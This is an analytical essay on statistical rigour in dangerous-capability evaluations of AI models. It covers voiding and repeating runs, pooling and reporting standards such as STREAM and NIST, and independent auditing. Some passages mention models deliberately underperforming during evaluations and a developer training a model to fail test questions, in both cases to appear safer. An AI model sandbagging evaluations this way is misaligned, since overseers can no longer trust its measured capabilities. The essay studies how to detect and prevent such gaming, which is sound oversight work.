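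People find ways around such a rule. Graham (2018), in *Out of Specification Guidance*, draws on 13 years of inspecting contract laboratories for the British medicines regulator. The most common fault she reports is that laboratories void bad results based on theories without real evidence. An AI developer could do the same by blaming "environment noise". The plan should list the acceptable causes for excluding a run and the evidence each one needs, and no cause should depend on whether the run succeeded.

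Another rule is to check clean runs for faults as carefully as adverse ones. This is an inference from how voiding runs changes the results, since voiding only adverse runs lowers the measured rate of dangerous results. A developer could apply the rule by having someone check every run's logs for faults before the runs are scored, so that the checker doesn't know which ones succeeded. For thousands of runs, a random sample would be enough. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic describing a similar check. The company drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, covering several checkpoints, and had a model look for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Those faults produce falsely clean runs, so a developer worried only about false alarms would have no reason to look for them.

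The limit on repeats also has a precedent in drug manufacturing. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) traces the warning against "testing into compliance" to the 1993 case *United States v. Barr Laboratories*. The court held that retesting cannot go on forever, and good industry practice is for the quality department to approve the number of retests before they start. The rule that a developer should pool all the runs of an AI evaluation is an inference from the statistics. The developer should pool only runs of the same task under comparable conditions. Otherwise, it could dilute two successes with hundreds of runs at a tiny computing budget.

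Properly pooled runs may still contain less information than the same number of independent runs. If the ten runs in each set share a server or a slow afternoon, their results will tend to be similar. Kaur gives a standard correction for related prompts, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With five sets of ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the fifty runs provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. If the model fails in all fifty, the upper bound on its success rate is then roughly 11 per cent instead of 6.

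Pooling also needs a rule that later clean runs cannot cancel a verified success. Drug manufacturers may not average a failed result with good ones to bring a batch within its limits, and Kaur's analysis supports treating capability the same way. If a checking procedure wrongly confirms a success 2 per cent of the time, a confirmed success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by up to 50. Clean runs barely change those odds when successes are rare. The rule is an inference, and it addresses only whether the model can do the task. The pooled runs are still needed to estimate how often it does.

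The rule that a developer must have replacement evidence before dropping a test is also an inference. It prevents the developer from losing the only working test for a particular danger. The replacement should be able to give an adverse result, and the developer should check this on a model known to have the capability. Anthropic's survey partly meets this standard, since employees could have answered that Opus 4.5 was able to do the job. The survey would have been more convincing if Anthropic had set in advance how many such answers would cross the threshold.

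All these rules depend on someone being willing to enforce them. Kaur argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods cannot remove. Inside Anthropic, a separate team reviewed and criticised the capability report on Claude Opus 4.5, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. One inference from the conflict of interest Kaur describes is that companies should go further and give people outside the release team a veto over exclusions. Those people would need to see the logs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Under those conditions, their approval would be weak evidence that an exclusion was justified.

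### The rules applied to two successes in ten

Suppose the developer's plan for the server test sets ten runs and allows one further set of forty. It lets the developer void a run only for a logged equipment fault, a refusal or a proven scoring error, and only if a reviewer outside the release team agrees. The model succeeds in two of the first ten runs.

Without the plan, the developer could try up to four more sets of ten and report only a set with no successes. If the true success rate is 20 per cent, the chance of getting at least one such set is 36.5 per cent. Under the plan, the developer must add the forty extra runs to the first ten. Even if none of the forty succeeded, which would happen about once in 7,500 times, the developer would have to report two successes in fifty runs, with an upper bound of about 12 per cent. If the reviewer had verified either success, that success would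 still prove that the model can take over the server.

The plan also allows for false alarms. If both successes were caused by server restarts, the reviewer could confirm this from the records and approve the correction. The extra forty runs would cost $3,400 at $85 each, but the delay would cost far more. In the earlier illustrations, two successes raised the experts' estimated probability that the model was dangerous to 51 per cent, and a false clearance cost $20 billion on average. The expected loss from releasing immediately would then be about $10 billion, so a week's review that settled the question would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales. The same delay might not be worthwhile if the experts already had strong reasons to think the model harmless.

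The delay need not be long if the paperwork is automated. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes registering AI research plans with an authority that would screen them for restricted work. It notes that American reviews of clinical trials and other research on people are much slower than an automated system could be. Software can record a plan in seconds. Reading the transcripts and finding the cause of a fault take longer, but a careful developer would have to do both anyway.

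False alarms are a bigger problem when verification is imperfect. Suppose the scoring script reports a false success in 2 per cent of runs, and the reviewer wrongly confirms one in twenty of those. Each run of a harmless model then has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a "verified" success, which no number of clean runs can cancel. The chance of at least one such success is about 5 per cent over fifty runs, and about 39 per cent over ten evaluations of fifty runs each. The rule therefore needs an exception for new evidence about the successful run. In the server example, an engineer could replay the model's exact commands on a fresh copy of the network. If the commands do not give control of the server, and nothing about the copy explains the difference, the reviewer can withdraw the success.

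## What developers should report and who checks it

Outsiders mostly see what a developer puts in its system card, so they wouldn't know if it had followed every rule for voiding and repeating runs. Suppose the developer of the server-hacking model reports there only that the model succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate would be 0.5 to 72 per cent if that was one success in five runs, but 13 to 29 per cent if it was twenty in a hundred.

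In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI evaluations as carefully as scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Readers cannot answer either question from a success rate alone.

### What a reader needs to know

For a single task, a reader can calculate an interval from the numbers of runs and successes. For several tasks, the reader needs both numbers for each task, because an average of 20 per cent could mean that the model always solves two tasks in ten and never solves the others, or that it solves each task in one run out of five.

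Voided runs can matter even more. If a developer reports no successes in 30 valid runs, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5 per cent. But suppose it also voided three runs that the scoring script had recorded as successes. Counting them would raise the bound to about 22 per cent. The developer may have been right to void them, since a faulty script could have produced all three successes. To judge whether it was right, a reader needs the number of voided runs, the recorded outcome of each, the reason for voiding it, and the result with those runs included. Readers need the same information about whole evaluations that the developer started and then dropped or made advisory.

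A report should also give the evaluation's settings, including the model version, prompts, tools, and limits on memory, time and text. In Anthropic's experiment on memory limits, changing the computer's resources alone moved a coding score by six percentage points. The report should state how often the grader agreed with an expert, what the rule for release was, and when the developer wrote that rule down.

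### A report on the backup server

None of this takes much space. The developer that investigated its ten runs, repaired the test and made thirty new ones could report everything in a table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Take control of the backup server in a sealed copy of a small, undefended company network. One task, so no claim about hacking in general. |
| Model and settings | Release candidate for the first ten runs; low-refusal version of the same model for the next thirty. Same tools and limits throughout (values attached). |
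| Rule, dated before the first run | Hold the release if a reviewer confirms any success. If there is none, release only when the upper bound is below 1 per cent. |
| First ten runs | 3 successes (2 found by the script, 1 by an expert), 3 tool crashes, 1 refusal, 3 runs in which the model got stuck |
| Rate with all ten runs | 3 in 10, or 30% (95% interval 7 to 65%) |
| Rate without the four interrupted runs | 3 in 6, or 50% (12 to 88%) |
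| Repairs | Fixed the tool; corrected the script; switched to the low-refusal version |
| Thirty new runs | 12 successes, or 40% (23 to 59%); no voided runs |
| Grading | Server records confirm all 12. An expert who had not seen the script's verdicts agreed with all 30. |
| Review | A reviewer outside the release team saw every log and approved the repairs. |
| Decision | Release held until stronger safeguards are in place |

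Readers can see that the decision was right without settling the argument about the crashes. Those who distrust the repairs can ignore the thirty new runs and use the first ten, and those who think the crashes should count as failures can use the figure of 30 per cent.

Exclusions can change the decision when no run succeeds. If the model had failed all six uninterrupted runs, excluding the other four would raise the upper bound from 26 to 39 per cent, so even an honest exclusion weakens the evidence of safety. The developer would need more runs to replace the excluded ones.

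### What the standards ask for

The most detailed published standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and for each one a report can earn full credit, half credit or none. Several of them bear directly on variable results:

| Subject | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
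| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Summary figures | The most relevant ones, such as the mean or maximum | The reason for choosing them |
| Thresholds | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against the capability | The score ranges, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Elicitation | A list of methods | Full details, including temperature and resource limits |
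| Human graders | Whether agreement was high | A statistic for agreement |
| AI graders | Whether anyone checked them against experts or another AI grader | A statistic for agreement |

A developer can therefore get half credit for uncertainty without reporting how many times it ran the test. That seems too generous, because a reader can't tell whether the interval comes from ten runs or a single run with many questions.

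The standard also includes example texts about an imaginary model. In one, the model averages 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with an interval from 42.1 to 52.5 per cent, and reaches 68.8 per cent in its best run. In another, a score below 60 per cent counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. If both applied to the same test, the model's average would fall below the threshold but its best run would exceed it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends publishing both figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. But a developer also has to decide in advance which one to compare with the threshold.

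None of the 28 criteria covers voided runs or abandoned evaluations. The closest one requires developers to explain how they handled questions with ambiguous answers. In one example, three graders discuss each answer on which they disagree and drop it if they can't reach a consensus, which removes 7 per cent of the answers. Exclusions like this could hide a danger. If a developer dropped seven of 100 answers this way and found nothing hazardous in the other 93, it could report a rate of zero, even though some graders might have thought all seven hazardous. The example does disclose the 7 per cent, and a criterion on exclusions would require every developer to disclose how much it left out.

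The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely. This is reasonable because a complete description lets other people notice the bad design.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which it defines as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than of its specific capabilities. Its advice on reporting also applies to dangerous-capability evaluations, though Anthropic did not write it mainly for them. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends that developers state their statistical uncertainty, check AI graders against human experts, and document test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

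The advice about graders matters because an AI grader can make the same mistake thousands of times. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. In a capability evaluation, that grader would miss successes. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. The percentage of conversations failed could be much higher than the percentage of individual responses that were harmful, so a report needs to state which percentage it gives.

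The American standards agency, NIST, addresses the subject more generally in its draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and lists three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

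A companion publication deals with the statistics. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports the agency's complaint that evaluators commonly confuse different measures of performance and often fail to quantify uncertainty properly. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose fitting an explicit statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and divides the variation in scores among its sources. For a release decision, this could show whether the developer should add tasks or runs, but it can't correct for runs the developer left out of the data.

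### How far company reports fall short

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assesses three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts reviewed most evaluations independently and then met to settle disagreements. The companies could object before the assessment became final.

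At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single evaluation met more than 11. The best-documented evaluation met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google reported confidence intervals for it but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no confidence intervals.

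Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. No company fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. These are two of the most important items to report when results vary, because a low score may be due to weak elicitation, and a company that never says what would change its conclusion can explain away a high score.

The choice of test format also affected what readers could learn. OpenAI's report showed o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scoring 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer to each question. It disclosed this format, and SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, had not yet published its recommendation. SecureBio later used a harder version in which the model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. A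 reader who saw only the first comparison would have missed this improvement.

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and Reed and colleagues note that some other companies had published too little to assess. A harsher critique from the same year, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that companies usually don't explain why apparently strong results indicate safety. It also argues that companies underestimate their models' capabilities because their elicitation is weak, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

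Some reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra included the indicative thresholds and let readers see how much the scoring of refusals affected the results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the company's thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and includes a section on its redactions. Anthropic also keeps a dated list of corrections in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including a trivial change to a general benchmark score, from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. A similar list for dangerous-capability results would show readers when a company had revised one.

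*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which participating teams reported "significant operational issues" with products and tools, which the company said were not necessarily due to the model's capability. If the issues had other causes, the results may understate what the model could do for a team with working tools. Readers would also need to know how many teams had trouble and how much time they lost.

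### What outside evaluators can check

An outsider can use a published report to recalculate the intervals, compare the decision with the rule, check whether a threshold has moved, and challenge the argument. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR had no issues with how the company presented the available evidence, but thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote one version of the review for the report as it stood on 27 April and another for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the main differences between them.

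With the transcripts, an expert can also check whether a success was genuine or whether a refusal ended a failed run. But the transcripts don't show whether any runs are missing. A developer that made five sets of ten runs and reported only a clean set could hand over ten complete and authentic transcripts. To catch this, an auditor needs the automatic log of every run, and preferably a separate record to compare it with, such as the computing bill. If the log lists ten runs and the bill covers fifty, the auditor can ask the developer about the other forty.

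Even with complete logs, an auditor can miss a rare event. Suppose a developer has made 1,000 runs, and in ten of them the model succeeded but the scoring script did not record the success. An auditor who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read about 260. An auditor would therefore do better to read every voided run and every recorded success, where mistakes matter most, and to sample the rest.

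Without raw logs, an auditor has to take the developer's word for the number of runs and the reasons for voiding any of them. Relying on a company's word has gone badly in other industries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

At least one company is giving independent evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess.

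With such access, an evaluator could answer most questions about exclusions, provided that the access covers the logs of abandoned runs as well as the final results. Even after seeing every log, the evaluator would still have to judge whether the tasks resemble a real attack and whether the model underperformed on purpose. The developer also decides who gets access. For example, according to eWeek, Anthropic withheld a model from AISI.

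### Whether the details are too dangerous to publish

Some details of a hazardous test could help an attacker, such as the prompts that made a model cooperate or the step of a virus protocol it got right. Anthropic gives this risk and the commercial sensitivity of its computing and training information as reasons for not publishing everything.

This is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but not the number of runs. The backup server table gives the number of successes, the crashes and the intervals without revealing how the model got in. When a test item is itself dangerous, *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets the developer black out the pathogen and the steps while leaving enough to show how difficult the task is. A developer that has to withhold more can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

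If an institute confirmed only that it had "reviewed" the evaluation, its statement would be of little use to readers. They need to know whether it saw every run, agreed with each exclusion, and would have reached the same conclusion.

Publishing a success rate can also be dangerous in itself, because attackers may learn from it that a model is worth trying. This is less of a concern if the developer is withholding the model, since attackers can't use it. If the model is already public, attackers can find out much of this themselves, though a task-by-task list might save them time. In that case, the developer could publish the overall verdict and the number of exclusions, and give the list only to auditors.

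Published questions can also leak into training data and inflate later models' scores. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train its model to refuse or fail those particular questions. Reed and colleagues reply that readers can learn a lot about a private test from a single example, even if the rest stays unpublished.

That protects the questions from everyone except the developer, who usually has the whole test already. Having someone else hold the questions would give stronger protection. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that their developers can't see. Researchers and other experts can contribute the data and tasks. If a government body did the same for hazardous tasks, it could publish its methods and counts in full without giving developers anything to train on.

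A smaller objection is that reporting takes extra work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes specimen answers for its criteria and reports that a few sentences were often enough. If a developer can't say how many runs it voided, its poor record-keeping is a more serious problem than the time needed to write a report.

### Mandatory testing

The NIST practices are voluntary, and so are the companies' promises to admit outside evaluators. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American lawmakers for binding rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests of the most advanced models, with access comparable to that of employees. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.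 According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposals are a minimum, and he opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

If an outside body runs the tests, it has the raw results from the start and no product to sell. But a legal duty to test would not by itself solve the problem of variable results. If the law required only ten runs, the tests would still miss many rare abilities. And if a developer could choose among licensed testers, it could keep switching testers until it got a clean result, just as it could keep repeating its own test. The law would therefore have to require developers to disclose every test they commission, and testers to report every run.

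The proposal also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve future ones. That would leave time to investigate a mixed result, though the wait applies to the company's own research and not to public release. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. For public release, one STREAM criterion is that developers state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Two weeks might be enough to read the transcripts of ten runs on a backup server, repair the tool and make thirty more runs, but would not be enough to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial with novices.
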